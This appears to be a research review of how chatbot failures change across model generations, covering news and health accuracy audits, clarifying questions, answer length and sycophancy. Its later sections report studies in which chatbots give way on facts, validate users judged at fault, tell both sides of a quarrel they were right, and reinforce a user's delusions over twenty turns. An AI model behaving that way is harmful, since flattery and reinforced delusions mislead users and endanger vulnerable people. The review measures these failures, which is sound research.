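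The first half of the claim, that factual errors are falling, therefore holds fairly well for OpenAI's models when errors are counted by individual statement. Most like-for-like comparisons show a fall, and several show a large one. It holds less well when errors are counted by whole answer, where the improvement ranges from 3% to 78%. OpenAI ran all of these tests itself, so the results need independent confirmation.

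### Audits of answers about the news

News is a hard test because the answer may not have existed the day before. Mirac Suzgun and James Zou tested six chatbots between 9 and 22 February 2026 for Stanford HAI's *Reading Today’s Headlines Through AI* (2026). Each day they wrote 25 multiple-choice questions for each of six regional BBC services, based on that day's reporting, for a total of 2,100 questions and 12,600 answers. Gemini 3 Flash got 95.6% right, Grok 4 95.0% and Gemini 3 Pro 93.7%. Together, the six chatbots got 1,497 answers (12%) wrong.

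These scores somewhat overstate the chatbots' accuracy, because users don't supply a list of options. When Suzgun and Zou asked for free responses instead, accuracy fell by 16 to 17 points, which would lower a score of 95% to about 78%. Accuracy in Hindi averaged 79.3%, compared with 88.9% to 91.3% in the other five services.

Most of the errors came from the search. In 38.8% of the wrong answers the chatbot hadn't found relevant material, and in 32.7% it had used a source on the same subject with different facts. When asked what share of the world's merchant sailors are Indian, one model answered 10%, a figure it took from an English-language industry site. The figure in the BBC Hindi article was 7%. When a chatbot did find a correct source, it almost always gave the correct answer.

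Publishers' decisions about who can use their pages complicate comparisons between generations of models. The BBC blocks some AI companies from copying its pages, and Stanford HAI found that Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 almost never cited the BBC, while Grok 4 did so in 28.5% of its answers. A new model could score worse than its predecessor simply because a publisher had blocked it, or better because its developer had signed a licence, even if the model itself had not improved.

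Suzgun and Zou also added a false detail to some of the questions from the US and Canada service. The four leading models they tested had scored 88% to 96% on the normal versions. With the false detail, Grok 4 scored 70% and GPT-5 only 19%. Gemini 3 Pro pointed out 80% of the false details but answered only 55% of the questions correctly, while Grok 4 pointed out 59% and often found the right facts anyway. People often misremember names and dates, but a test made only of well-formed questions would not show how models handle such mistakes.

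In a study that the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC published in October 2025, journalists found a significant issue in 45% of chatbots' answers about the news. They counted problems with sourcing as well as accuracy, so 45% isn't the share of answers with a false statement. The difference between 45% and Stanford's 12% also doesn't show an improvement between October and February, because the journalists graded open answers on several qualities, while the Stanford team marked multiple-choice questions.

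### Full Fact's trial and the companies' objections

Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, tested chatbots on the claims its reporters were investigating. From February 2026, the reporters wrote a neutral question about each claim and put it to Grok, ChatGPT and several Gemini models just before publishing their own article. They recorded 39 major errors in five months. Several models identified a fake picture of a broken Ryanair cabin window as real, and ChatGPT misidentified a video game clip as footage of Israeli missile defences.

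Full Fact doesn't give the number of answers it checked, so the 39 errors can't be turned into a rate. The questions were also unusually difficult, because reporters picked claims that were already misleading people and asked about them when there was little reliable material online.

OpenAI and Google objected that Full Fact had used a programming interface rather than the products most people use. OpenAI added that the questions contained links to social media posts, and that providing the image or video file itself might have changed the answer. Google said that the Gemini models were out of date, and that when it put the same claims to the Gemini website they were "consistently debunked". The objection about the interface is reasonable. Google's retest is weaker evidence, because it took place after Full Fact had contacted the company, when many of the fact checks were already online.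 Full Fact had found that chatbots often, but not always, corrected themselves once they could read its article. In one case, Grok withdrew a quotation it had falsely attributed to Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York, but then made a new error by saying that he wasn't the mayor.

Full Fact's list of errors also allows a small comparison between model generations. Of the 33 entries from before publication, Gemini 2.5 Pro appears in 10 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 7, including 3 that name both. If Full Fact put every question to both models, only the older one was wrong on 7 questions and only the newer one on 4. Two equally reliable models would produce a split at least this uneven about 55% of the time, so the list is consistent with an improvement but very weak evidence for one.

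Asking the same questions repeatedly is a better way to find trends. Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* describes how the charity put the same questions to leading models every day for ten weeks. Its staff scored the answers to 22 of the questions by hand. The models were accurate on many questions, and none repeated the main falsehoods behind the more sensitive ones. But they sometimes gave outdated information as current, or described a rule from one part of the UK as if it applied everywhere. Some also changed their answers from one day to the next, so an audit that asks each question once can make a model look more or less accurate than it usually is. Full Fact plans to publish further rounds over the next year. If it keeps the questions and scoring the same, and updates the reference answers when the facts change, it will have the kind of series that is missing now.

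### Health audits and the age of the models

In April 2026, *BMJ Open* published an audit of Gemini, DeepSeek, Meta AI, ChatGPT and Grok. According to CIDRAP's *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time*, the researchers asked each chatbot 50 questions about cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance. Two experts in each subject rated the answers, and they found 30% of the 250 somewhat problematic and 19.6% highly problematic. Open-ended questions produced 40 of the 49 highly problematic answers. No chatbot produced a fully accurate list of references.

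The researchers collected these answers in February 2025, six months before GPT-5 was released. By the time the paper appeared, OpenAI had also released GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. A reader who saw the headline in April 2026 would naturally have assumed it described the chatbot on their phone. Someone who ordered audits by publication date could even find that accuracy was getting worse, if a slow journal published older answers after a quick preprint had reported newer ones. Audits have to be ordered by the date of the answers and the version of the model.

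The researchers also designed the questions to test whether the chatbots would give way when pushed towards misinformation. They acknowledge that this may have overstated how common bad answers are in ordinary use. Putting the same 50 questions to current models would still be a good test of progress, if the experts rated old and new answers together without knowing which was which.

The closest thing to a repeated health test is OpenAI's HealthBench, which grades answers in 5,000 health conversations, each against its own criteria. For the GPT-5.5 card, OpenAI recalculated the scores of five releases, adjusting for length because longer answers can score higher without being more useful. GPT-5 scored 57.7, GPT-5.1 50.9, GPT-5.2 56.8, GPT-5.4 54.0 and GPT-5.5 56.5. On a version for clinicians, the score rose from 46.2 for GPT-5 to 51.8 for GPT-5.5.

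The score for general health questions could have stayed flat even if false statements became less common, because its criteria cover more than accuracy. They include whether the model asks for missing information, and OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4 asked for it much less than GPT-5.2 did. Such changes in behavior could have offset the gain from fewer false statements.

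### Errors found by deliberate search

A fixed set of questions becomes less useful as models improve, because the models get nearly all of them right. *PROBELLM* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that looks for new errors. It starts with questions from five existing tests, and a language model (GPT-5.2 in the main experiment) writes variations on them. Some variations stay close to a question that the model being tested got wrong, and others try a different subject. The model writing the questions can search the web and run code to establish the right answer, and GPT-5.2 then judges the tested model's reply.

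To decide which question to build on next, the program gives each one a score:

score = *E* / *N* + *β* √(log *M* / *N*).

Here *N* is the number of variations the program has already tried on that question, *E* is how many of them the target model got wrong, and *M* is the number of tries on the question one level up in the search. The first term is larger for questions where the model often fails, the second is larger for questions the program has hardly explored, and *β* sets the balance between them.

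GPT-4o-mini got between 56% and 76% of the generated questions wrong, depending on the starting test, and Gemini 2.5 Flash got between 38% and 54% wrong. People using these models for ordinary questions would not expect so many errors, because the program concentrates on areas where the model is weak, while users ask about whatever they need to know.

To see how this affects a trend, suppose 95% of users' questions are everyday ones and 5% are specialised. The search program, however, asks specialised questions 80% of the time because it finds more errors there.

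| | Everyday questions wrong | Specialised questions wrong | Error rate for users | Error rate in the search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older model | 1% | 50% | 3.5% | 40.2% |
| Newer model, better at specialised questions | 1% | 20% | 2.0% | 16.2% |
| Newer model, no everyday errors | 0% | 50% | 2.5% | 40.0% |

In the second row, the search rate falls by 60% and the users' rate by 43%. In the last row, users encounter over a quarter fewer errors, but the search rate hardly changes.

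Such a search is more useful for finding where errors remain. Huang and colleagues compared successive GPT and Mistral models and found that the newer models' failures were concentrated in fewer and narrower areas, such as the hyperfine splitting of atomic energy levels. Very few people ask a chatbot about that, but those who do may get a wrong answer from a model that has answered all their other questions correctly.

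## Testing for misread requests, missing questions and overlong answers

A chatbot can misread a request, fail to ask a necessary question or write too much in a single answer, so researchers can test for these failures without a long conversation. They are harder to score than a wrong date because the right response depends on what the user wanted.

### When asking beats guessing

Not every unclear request needs a question. Let *p* be the chance that the model guesses wrong, *C* the cost of a wrong guess to the user, and *c* the cost of one more turn. Asking is better when

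*p* × *C* > *c*.

Suppose users write about "Georgia" without saying whether they mean the country or the US state, and answering a clarifying question takes them half a minute. That figure and the other numbers in the table are invented.

| Request | Chance of a wrong guess | Cost of a wrong guess | Expected cost of guessing | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The capital of Georgia | 30% | 0.5 minutes | 0.15 minutes | Guess |
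| A packing list for a week in Georgia | 30% | 5 minutes | 1.5 minutes | Ask |
| Travel insurance for Georgia | 5% | 300 minutes | 15 minutes | Ask |

When asked for the capital of Georgia, the model could also name both Tbilisi and Atlanta. Giving both answers works when they are short, but two packing lists would be too long.

The formula assumes that the user's reply removes all chance of error. If some chance remains, it has to be subtracted from *p*.

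A newer model may also be right to ask fewer questions. If it infers enough from the rest of the request to cut the chance of a wrong packing list from 30% to 8%, guessing loses the user only 0.4 minutes on average, and a question would take more time than it saves. So not every unasked question is a failure, as Potts and Sudhof found in their replay.

### How often models ask

In *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (2025) measured how often chatbots ask for clarification in logs from WildChat and Microsoft's Bing Chat. They compared these logs with MultiWOZ, a set of dialogues in which a person plays the assistant. GPT-4o-mini labelled the turns, and its labels matched human ones fairly well. Each figure is a share of that speaker's turns.

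| | Chatbot logs | Person as assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant asks for clarification | 2% | 2% |
| Assistant gives more than the user asked for | 45% | 5% |
| User corrects a misunderstanding | 18% | 3% |
| User restates the request | 5% | 4% |

The human assistants asked clarifying questions no more often than the chatbots, so 2% isn't low in itself. But chatbot users had to correct misunderstandings six times as often, which suggests that the chatbots should have asked more often, given the requests they received. The comparison is rough, because MultiWOZ users had set tasks such as booking a hotel, while WildChat users asked for anything they liked.

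Shaikh and colleagues also built a test, RIFTS, from 1,740 opening messages in WildChat. They trained a model to forecast how a user would react after each message, and kept the messages where the forecast was confident and correct. A chatbot passes if it asks for clarification where the original user later corrected or clarified something, asks a follow-up question where the user later built on the answer, and simply answers the rest.

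The tested models scored 23% on average, below the 33% expected from random choice. They behaved correctly on 96% of the messages that needed no question, but on only 2% of those that did need one. The reasoning model o3-mini scored 25.3%, the same as GPT-4o.

These scores show that models rarely ask questions, but they don't measure how often models fail their users. The users in WildChat were reacting to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and a better answer might have needed no correction. In one RIFTS message, a user asks what causes tailbone pain. Many users would be content with a list of common causes and advice on when to see a doctor, but the test would mark that answer wrong.

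### Older and newer models on unclear requests

Deng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *InteractComp*, tested several successive models on the same unclear questions. Each of the 210 questions has two plausible answers, one well known and one obscure. The obscure one is correct, but the question leaves out the details that tell them apart. The model can search the web, answer, or ask yes-or-no questions of a simulated user that has the missing details.

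| Model | Share of rounds spent asking | Correct, free to search and ask | Correct, given the missing details |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.3% | 7.6% | 40.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 34.0% | 10.8% | – |
| GPT-5 | 30.9% | 13.7% | 67.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 27.6% | 8.1% | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 10.8% | 7.5% | 59.1% |

GPT-5 got about 29 of the 210 questions right, compared with 16 for GPT-4o. Deng and colleagues call this stagnation, because scores on BrowseComp, a web-search test with complete questions, rose from about 10% to 70% over 15 months.

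The last column shows that GPT-5 lost most of its gains over GPT-4o by not asking for missing details. Out of 100 questions, the number that a model got wrong even with all the details fell from 59 for GPT-4o to 32 for GPT-5. The number it could have answered, but didn't because it lacked the details, rose from 33 to 54. (This assumes that a model given the details would still get right every question it got right without them.) Both models lost about 80% of the questions within their ability, so GPT-5 was no worse at finding out what it needed. It lost more questions because it could answer more of them when given the details.

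When the researchers removed web search, so that the models could only ask questions and answer, the newer model, GPT-5, got 25.2% right, while GPT-4o stayed at 7.6%. GPT-5 evidently made better use of questions when it had nothing else to rely on. *Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) reports a similar effect in ten older models, which asked even less often when given Wikipedia passages along with an ambiguous question.

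InteractComp may understate progress. While building it, the researchers rewrote any question that at least two of GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4 could answer without asking. They didn't do the same for GPT-4o, so the filter removed questions that suited the newer models. The benchmark's questions are also designed to point to a more famous wrong answer, and real users rarely ask questions like that.

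*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested more recent models on 48 computer tasks, such as setting permissions on a folder. The models were GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna, two DeepSeek V4 models and GLM-5.3. Each task had a complete version and six others in which the goal, the context or the restrictions were vague or missing. Nobody replied if a model asked a question.

When the goal was unclear, the completion rate fell by 57 percentage points, partly because some models stopped to ask. When the restrictions were unclear, it fell by only 2 points, but the share of runs that respected the restrictions fell by 73 points. The models generally finished the job but did something the user would have forbidden. The test also enforced some restrictions that were not in the request, so no assistant could have known about those without asking.

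Huang and colleagues then estimated how much the models' questions would have helped if someone had answered them. For each run in which a model asked a question, they substituted that model's average result on the complete task. This recovered unfinished work but left most of the broken restrictions in place. The models seem to have asked mainly when they couldn't continue, rather than when they were about to break a restriction.

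How often models asked questions also varied more with the surrounding software, which passes instructions to the model and runs its tools, than with the model itself. Researchers who compare an older model in one app with a newer model in another could therefore mistake a difference between the apps for a difference between the models. Newer models also don't always ask more, as the fall from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 on OpenAI's health test shows.

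### A good answer to the wrong question

When a chatbot misreads a request, it gives a competent answer to something the user didn't ask. The clearest evidence is the user's next message, which might explain that they wanted the code in JavaScript, not Python. But most of the conversations that Zhao and colleagues collected have only one exchange, so they contain no such message.

Even when the user replies, readers disagree about what the reply means. Two people who labelled conversations for *WildFeedback* agreed only moderately on whether a user was dissatisfied (a kappa of 0.54), and GPT-4 found 48% of the dissatisfaction cases that people had marked. Users also change their minds. Someone who receives a formal letter and asks for a friendlier one may have wanted a formal letter until they read it.

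A judge model may also misread a request in the same way as the chatbot, because it sees the same words. If both read "Georgia" as the US state, the judge will pass a packing list for Atlanta when the user is flying to Tbilisi.

Researchers can avoid this by deciding on the intended meaning before the test. *Who is the richest club in the championship?* (2026) does so with existing tests of factual knowledge, and estimates that between 16% and just over 50% of the questions are underspecified, depending on the test. The question in the title, for example, doesn't name the country, the season or the measure of wealth. The researchers rewrote such questions to add the missing details without changing the correct answer, and models then scored higher.

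If a model gets the original question wrong but the rewritten one right, the error came from misreading the question rather than from a gap in knowledge. If it gets both wrong, it probably lacks the knowledge. The method may overcount misreadings, because the added details can also help a model recall or find the answer. Still, testing two generations of a model on both versions would show whether misreadings and gaps in knowledge fall at the same rate, and how many "factual errors" on such tests are misreadings.

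So far, comparisons of chatbot generations provide little evidence about misreading itself. Off-topic answers disappeared in Potts and Sudhof's replay, which is encouraging, but an answer can stay on topic and still miss the point of the request.

### How answer length has changed

Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts*, found that people gave GPT-3.5 higher scores than GPT-4o. Professional writers wrote conversations on everyday topics such as tutoring, cooking and customer service. The researchers gave each model a conversation up to a certain point and had it write the assistant's next message. Five annotators compared that message with the writer's own for content and style, and judged whether it reasonably continued the conversation.

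The result surprised the researchers, so they examined 60 turns where the two models' scores differed. GPT-4o's messages tended to be wordier and less engaging, which the researchers consider a plausible explanation for its lower scores.

The scores often reflect how closely a message matched one writer's version rather than which model the annotators preferred, since they never compared GPT-3.5 with GPT-4o. Their instructions also penalised length, so a message that included everything in the writer's version but was wordier could get at most 3 out of 5 for content. The two models scored about the same on whether a message was reasonable, which is closer to what a user would care about. The trend didn't continue with GPT-5, which scored higher than both older models.

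A model that has learned to ask questions can still ask too many at once. In one example from the study, a model sent a car buyer six numbered questions about towing, passengers, fuel, budget, brand and features. The human writer had suggested one popular truck and asked whether the buyer had driven it. An annotator rated the model's message as an unreasonable way to continue the conversation.

Borisov, Gröger and colleagues (2026), in *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?*, measured length while holding the necessary content constant. They wrote 304 prompts that need only a very short reply, together with the shortest reply that would do. If *L* is the length of a model's answer in characters and *B* the length of that shortest reply, then

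excess length = max(0, *L* − *B*).

Some prompts are unclear messages, such as "help" or a row of dots, that need only a brief question in reply. Others ask for a single fact or one line of code. The table gives the median excess length for each group and the average of the three medians.

| Model | Unclear messages | Single facts | One line of code | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 18 | 36 | 14 | 23 |
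| GPT-4 | 44 | 28 | 82 | 51 |
| o3 | 97 | 47 | 110 | 84 |
| GPT-5.2 | 190 | 50 | 21 | 87 |

The average excess length nearly quadrupled from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.2. Between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, most of the overall increase came from unclear messages, while the excess on code fell by three quarters. The test doesn't check what the extra text contains. GPT-5.2 may have guessed at what the user wanted, or it may have asked a longer question with a few options, which could be more useful than "Could you clarify your question?"

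Across 57 models with known release dates, newer ones were slightly wordier (a correlation of 0.21). But release date accounts for only about 4% of the variation, and chance alone would produce a correlation at least this strong about 12% of the time. GPT-5 added only 8.5 extra characters when asked for a single fact, the fewest of all 76 models tested. GPT-5.2 ranked ninth for brevity, with an average excess of about one sentence.

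These prompts are unlike most requests, and an extra sentence in an answer about the capital of Australia does little harm. For longer answers, the evidence is mixed. Over-delivery rose in Potts and Sudhof's replay, though the judges often disagreed about that label. OpenAI's counts of claims per answer fell with GPT-5 and rose with GPT-5.5.

### What training rewards

Much of the training that turns a language model into a chatbot relies on comparing answers. People or judge models choose the better of two answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the chatbot learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. If longer answers tend to win, the chatbot learns to write longer answers.

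Borisov and colleagues review evidence that reward models can learn to score longer answers higher even when the extra text doesn't help, and that GPT-4 as a judge tends to favour the longer of two equally good answers. In *Over-Reasoning and Redundant Calculation of Large Language Models*, Chiang and Lee (2024) gave models problems whose answers were already in the text. The models often did unnecessary calculations, which sometimes introduced errors. As a judge, GPT-4 preferred long wrong answers to short correct ones.

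Not all excess length comes from such rewards. Borisov and colleagues also cite work showing that models write more when they are less certain, and that these wordy answers are less often right. If uncertainty is part of the cause, more knowledge should make answers shorter even if raters' preferences stay the same.

The same kind of training can discourage questions. Suppose a rater gives a guess 6 points out of 10, a clarifying question 3, and the answer that would follow the user's reply 9. A user might prefer to answer the question and get the better result. But if training scores only the next message, it rewards the guess more than the question, because the score for the later answer is left out.

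Su and Cardie propose an explanation of this kind but don't test it. Shaikh and colleagues point to another possible cause. Models tend to carry out instructions even before developers train them to, probably because their training text contains so many examples of this. Rewards may strengthen the habit rather than create it.

If training causes the behaviour, different training should change it. *CLEAT* (2026) describes a model trained to decide when a question is worth asking. Given a mix of vague and complete instructions, the model asked a question before answering 85.6% of the vague ones. It chose correctly between asking and answering on 84% of the whole set. A model that always asked could match that only if at least 84% of the instructions were vague.

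*Beyond the Assistant Turn* (Shekkizhar, Cosentino and Earle, 2026) used a less direct test. After a model had answered, the researchers had it write the user's next message, and a judge checked whether that message responded to the answer. In the Qwen3.5 family, accuracy on school mathematics rose from 42% for the smallest model to 97% for the largest, but hardly any of the messages responded to the answer. When the researchers let the models choose less likely words, the share of messages that did so rose from 0% to 22% for one model. Training a small model on whole conversations also raised this share. These models differ in size but not generation, and writing a believable user message isn't the same as helping a user. But the result fits the idea that models can have abilities that their usual output doesn't show.

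### When an instruction removes the failure

A model that asks a good question when told to seems able to ask one. If capability is what a model can do when tested, a fault that disappears with an instruction is a matter of default behaviour rather than capability. It is hard to establish how much of the fault the instruction removes.

Su and Cardie asked models whether questions were ambiguous, and most models correctly identified about 60% to 80% of the ambiguous ones. When the same models were asked to answer the questions, at most about 5% of their replies to ambiguous questions asked for clarification. This gap may not show that models notice ambiguity and fail to ask about it, because most were worse at recognising clear questions, and several called more than half of them ambiguous.

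Suppose a model correctly labels 70% of ambiguous questions and 40% of clear ones, and that 20 of every 100 questions are ambiguous. If it asked for clarification whenever it labelled a question ambiguous, it would ask 14 useful questions and 48 needless ones. Such a model can label questions on request but can't yet tell when to ask. The prompt to answer may also have discouraged questions, so the 5% may not reflect default behaviour alone.

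Shaikh and colleagues raised the RIFTS score of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, to 54% by adding an instruction to ask a question. That was about twice the score of the best model without such an instruction. But they added it only when a separate forecasting model predicted that a question would help, so Llama didn't have to make the harder decision of when to ask. They had also used the same kind of forecasting model to select the test messages, which probably made the method look better than it would on other requests.

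Chatbots also need to ask the right questions. In InteractComp, GPT-5's accuracy rose from 20% to 40% when it had to ask at least eight questions before answering, but Claude Sonnet 4's improved only modestly. Even GPT-5 remained well below the 68% it reached when given all the details. GPT-4o-mini asked questions in 74% of its rounds but got only 7% of the answers right.

*Asking What Matters* (2026) grades the questions a model asks about 500 software problem reports that have had some details removed. A question is answerable if it asks for one of the removed details, unanswerable if the user probably wouldn't know the answer, and redundant if the answer is already in the request. A test that only counted questions would give a model equal credit for all three.

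Some of the work that Borisov and colleagues review found that models often used more words than necessary even when explicitly told to be concise. GPT-4 did so about half the time on some tasks.

Each of these failures is partly a default that developers can change and partly a skill that models still lack, such as judging when a question is worth the user's time. The default matters as much to users as the missing skill, because most people will never type the instruction that would change the default. Developers can add that instruction to the hidden text that opens every conversation, so they can make an existing model ask more or fewer questions without releasing a new one.

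## Testing for flattery and bad advice in long conversations

Many people enjoy flattery, so they are less likely to complain about it than about a misread request, which usually annoys them. Sycophancy (flattery or undue agreement) also depends on what the user believes, how they feel and how long they keep pushing, all of which a neutral question leaves out.

Flattery takes at least two forms. A chatbot can give way on a fact, such as by dropping its correct answer when a user insists that the Second World War ended in 1946. Anyone can check that date in an encyclopedia. A chatbot can also endorse a user's conduct, such as by telling someone who admits to reading their partner's messages that they did nothing wrong. That judgment can't be checked against a reference book, and the answer may contain no false statements.

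### How the tests work

*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) used three established tests. In SycEval, which covers facts, the model answers a question about mathematics or medicine and then faces increasingly forceful objections: a plain contradiction, a claim to authority, an argument and finally a citation. The score is how often the model abandons a right answer for a wrong one. In a second test, which covers opinions, a user describes their background and beliefs, then asks the model to choose between two positions in politics, philosophy or language technology. The score is how often the model picks the user's side.

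The third test, ELEPHANT, examines how chatbots respond to users' conduct, using posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. When the forum has decided that the poster was in the wrong, a judge model checks whether the chatbot validates the poster's behaviour, softens its criticism or accepts the poster's framing. A separate measure, moral sycophancy, needs no judge model. It presents each side of the same quarrel to the chatbot in separate conversations and counts the cases where the chatbot tells both people they were not in the wrong.

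*Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (Klem and Peters, 2026) gives the example of a 15-year-old who was angry that their mother had gone out for drinks without making dinner. The mother asked whether she had been wrong to go. The chatbot told each of them that they weren't at fault. However, the test allows only two verdicts, so a model has no other way to answer that neither person behaved badly.

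The choice of test can reverse the result. Klem and Peters note that Gemini was the most sycophantic model on SycEval and the least sycophantic on ELEPHANT. The simplest tests may also have become too easy. In *Narration-of-Thought* (2026), recent models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 nano, gave sycophantic answers to older kinds of test question in 0% to 6.7% of cases. The sample was small and included no older models, so it can't show that sycophancy has fallen, but it suggests that openly giving in is now rare on questions like these.

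### Sycophancy by release date

Advice has improved less. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) compared 54 models from eight companies. They sent each model two opening messages about each of 30 decisions, such as how to invest money or how much to give a stranger. The user leaned toward opposite choices in the two messages. Claude Sonnet 4 counted the arguments for and against the user's leaning.

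Averaging over both leanings cancels out any imbalance in the model's arguments that doesn't depend on the user. Suppose a model always gives *a* arguments for one option and *b* for the other, whatever the user says. The share of arguments that support the user's leaning is *a* / (*a* + *b*) in one conversation and *b* / (*a* + *b*) in the other, which averages one half. An average above one half therefore means that the user's leaning changed the advice.

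All 54 models scored above one half. The first few were somewhat less sycophantic than later ones, and scores have risen slightly since 2024, though that rise could easily be chance (p = 0.136). About a quarter of the replies contained no arguments either way, and Conlon and Schwardmann scored these as one half, which makes any trend harder to see. They also scored only first replies, so a newer model could be better at holding its position under pressure without scoring better on this test.

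Sycophantic advice can still be useful. In an experiment with 1,500 participants, 62% of the arguments given by the baseline chatbots, GPT-4o and GPT-5.2, supported what the participant already leaned towards. But the conversations moved choices away from those leanings on average, and participants made smaller errors on tasks with a right answer than they did without a chatbot. When the researchers instructed the chatbots to be more sycophantic, the share of supporting arguments rose to 77% and the shift away from participants' leanings largely disappeared. Users may therefore do better with flattering advice than with no advice, but not as well as they could.

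Anthropic reports a small recent improvement. Its system card for Claude Opus 5.5 gives an average sycophancy score of 1.60 on a scale from 1 to 10, down from 1.77 for Opus 5, according to *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026). Anthropic ran about 4,000 automated investigations of each model. If a score of 1 means no sycophancy, the part of the score above 1 fell by just over a fifth.

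### When the user wants to be heard

Someone who writes about a bereavement may want a listener, and offering them five sensible coping strategies at once can be poor support. In a study of emotional support, Huang and colleagues call the ability to hold back "advice restraint". They tested 49 models from eight families, released over 24 months, and collected about 17,800 judged conversations. For three turns, GPT-5.5 played a user dealing with grief, loneliness or another difficulty, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the chatbot from 1 to 10 on nine qualities.

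Most model families held steady or improved on advice restraint. The large exception was GPT-5, which scored 2.44 points lower than GPT-4.1 on 26 shared scenarios (95% confidence interval 1.67 to 3.17). The next-largest fall between successive models was 0.47 points, from Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6. GPT-5.4 regained 1.71 points but remained about 0.65 below GPT-4.1. Opus 4.7 scored 0.30 higher than Opus 4.6, and GLM-5 scored 1.66 higher than GLM-4.5-Air. (The paper is inconsistent about the gains: it puts 25 of 26 changes within one point, but elsewhere lists six gains of more than two.)

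An overall score would have hidden GPT-5's problem. One of the nine qualities fell by 2.44, but their average fell by only 0.32. The fall in that one quality accounts for 0.27 of the drop.

GPT-5 could still listen when instructed to. When Huang and colleagues told it to reflect and validate unless the user asked for advice, its score rose by 3.46 points to 9.32, higher than GPT-4.1 scored without the instruction. GPT-4.1 gained only 0.75 points from the same instruction, which could be chance. As with clarifying questions, much of the failure came from the model's default behavior.

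The researchers also checked whether their method had produced the fall. It remained when models from three other families played the user (1.38 to 2.22 points) and when the researchers used a longer list of qualities (2.53 points). But the size of the fall probably depends on the judge. The gain from the instruction was 1.67 points with GPT-5.4 as judge and 1.50 with GLM-5, less than half the figure with Claude, because Claude had scored GPT-5's default answers unusually low. Those low scores probably exaggerate the fall from GPT-4.1 too.

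The judges' scores also agreed only weakly with human ratings of support conversations, so the study is better evidence of what GPT-5 did than of how much users minded. In a simpler count based on the wording of the answers, GPT-5 gave unsolicited advice about 1.9 times as often as GPT-4.1, which supports the finding about behaviour.

### Twenty turns with a trusting user

Three turns are too few to show what happens when a chatbot and a user encourage each other. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) ran 56 conversations of 20 turns each with GPT-4o and GPT-5, using 14 opening messages. In one message, a user who had slept for two hours said that lifts were stopping at whichever floor the user thought of. Others were about vaccine contracts, UFOs or control of the weather. Another model, Kimi K2, played a trusting user who could be led into delusional thinking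 but wouldn't start it.

Each model received every opening message twice, once through the programming interface and once through ChatGPT, where research assistants pasted it in. Two assistants marked each instance of four harmful and four helpful behaviours and rated its strength from 1 to 3. The table shows the average total strength per turn.

| Behaviour | GPT-4o, programming interface | GPT-5, programming interface | GPT-4o, ChatGPT | GPT-5, ChatGPT |
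|---|---|---|---|---|
| All harmful behaviours | 12.70 | 1.95 | 7.40 | 2.26 |
| Reinforcing a delusion | 6.59 | 1.02 | 3.57 | 1.06 |
| Sycophancy | 1.98 | 0.77 | 1.66 | 0.78 |
| All helpful behaviours | 0.29 | 5.05 | 2.39 | 3.22 |
| Pushing back | 0.06 | 0.63 | 0.31 | 0.44 |
| Suggesting outside help | 0.02 | 1.50 | 0.81 | 0.85 |

In ChatGPT, GPT-5 clearly reinforced fewer delusions than GPT-4o. Harmful behaviours were 69% lower and sycophancy was 53% lower. The test used only 14 conversations per model, but the difference in sycophancy is nearly three times its standard error. Kirgis and colleagues also write that GPT-5 pushes back more. However, helpful behaviours in ChatGPT were 0.31 with GPT-4o and 0.44 with GPT-5, a difference smaller than its standard error, so GPT-5 may not have challenged users any more often.

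They also write that GPT-5 was sycophantic on almost every turn, which overstates the result. Each instance adds at least 1 to the total, so a score of 0.78 means at most 0.78 instances per turn, and several may have occurred in the same turn. The two assistants agreed poorly about sycophancy (a kappa of 0.20) and better about delusions (0.48), so the evidence for the improvement on delusions is stronger.

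In ChatGPT, GPT-4o and GPT-5 suggested outside help about equally often on average, but at different points in the conversation. GPT-4o did so most often around the fourth turn and less often after that, while GPT-5 did so more often as the conversation went on. A test that stopped after four turns would have favoured GPT-4o, although a user who is becoming more deluded needs help more at the end.

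### The product and the programming interface

Harmful behaviours fell by 85% from GPT-4o to GPT-5 when tested through the programming interface, but by 69% in the product people use. Most of this gap comes from GPT-4o, which behaved much worse through the programming interface. The difference for GPT-5 is small enough to be due to chance.

Some of the answers that Kirgis and colleagues attributed to GPT-4o in ChatGPT may have come from a newer model, which would make the two generations look more alike than they were. In a September 2025 statement reproduced in Willison (2025), Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said that OpenAI had started testing a system that could send individual messages to GPT-5 or a reasoning model when a conversation became sensitive or emotional.

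In ELEPHANT, models usually look more sycophantic through the consumer product than through the programming interface. Klem and Peters gave four models 1,000 posts by people whom the forum had judged at fault and 1,000 pairs of opposing accounts. They submitted each request once through the programming interface and three times through the consumer product. The table combines all four measures of social sycophancy.

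| Model | Programming interface | Consumer product |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 63.6% | 81.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 45.4% | 63.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 47.1% | 57.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 68.3% | 60.5% |

DeepSeek's result comes from moral sycophancy. It told both sides they were not at fault in 82.3% of pairs through the programming interface, but in 43.0% in the product. The companies may add different instructions to their products, which could explain the gap, but the cause can't be identified from the study.

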